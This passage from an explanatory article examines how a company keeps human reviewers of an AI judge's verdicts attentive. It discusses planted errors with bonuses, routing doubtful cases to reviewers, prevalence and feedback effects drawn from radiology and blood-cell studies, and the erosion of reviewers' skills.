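They propose planting errors. Suppose the company replaces the AI's verdict with a wrong one in 10% of reviews and pays $25 for each planted error that a reviewer corrects. Reviewers who can't tell which cases are planted have a reason to check them all. The bonus averages $2.50 a review, however rarely the AI itself makes a mistake. But the company then uses 50 of its 500 reviews on cases whose answers it already knows.

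In simulations with survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues' method reached the same precision as its rivals for 70–80% less money. The simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, but real reviewers may not. Planted errors must also look natural, and reusing mistakes the AI really made is one way to ensure that.

Keeping reviewers attentive also costs less when they are sent doubtful cases. If 40% of the judge's unsure verdicts are wrong, the reward in the formula is $6.25, compared with $125 for confident verdicts with a 2% error rate. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) shows how well this can work when the doubts are accurate. Its separate estimate of whether a model had the right answer for each business transaction predicted human corrections much better than the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.845 against 0.662). Of the 20% of transactions with the lowest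 estimates, 92.5% needed correcting, which gives reviewers of such a set good reason to stay alert.

The advantage of reviewing close calls depends on whether effort can correct the errors. In a true near-tie, the judge may contradict the recorded answer half the time, but a careful reviewer will do no better than a careless one, so paying reviewers for accuracy on these cases rewards luck.

### What a diet of hard cases does to reviewers

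Reviewers who see only doubtful cases may also lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises this concern about hospitals where AI would clear the normal scans. Radiologists would get a more tiring mix of cases, and their threshold for calling a scan abnormal might shift. Suggested remedies include more breaks and randomly allocated normal scans.

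Research on rare targets supports the concern about thresholds, but the direction of the shift is hard to predict. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people usually report too few targets when targets are rare and report them more readily when they are common. Some experiments found the opposite at low frequencies, and the direction can depend on whether people get feedback on their accuracy after each case. Under the usual pattern, a reviewer used to doubtful verdicts, 40% of them wrong, might reject too many sound ones in a random audit.

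Feedback can correct such habits. In the field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looked for blasts, a type of abnormal blood cell, in unlabelled images, 20% of which showed them. They also received feedback on a separate set of images with known answers. They missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled images when blasts appeared in half of the feedback images rather than 20%. The company could also use its planted errors for feedback, and adjust their share if reviewers approve or reject too much.

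Long-term loss of skill is harder to correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the abilities that oversight requires, and that people are least prepared for the rare cases where those abilities matter most. Someone who only approves or rejects proofs may gradually get worse at finding sign errors. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests taking the AI away from time to time so that people practise without it.

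Mixing in ordinary cases helps only if reviewers examine them properly. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans it had left unclassified. The normal scans may have been easier to read, and the researchers calculated that even if nobody had read them, detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI. But a reviewer who hurries through a random audit because the judge was confident is likely to miss the errors it is meant to find. The company should mix the audit cases with the doubtful ones and hide the judge's confidence from reviewers in all of them.
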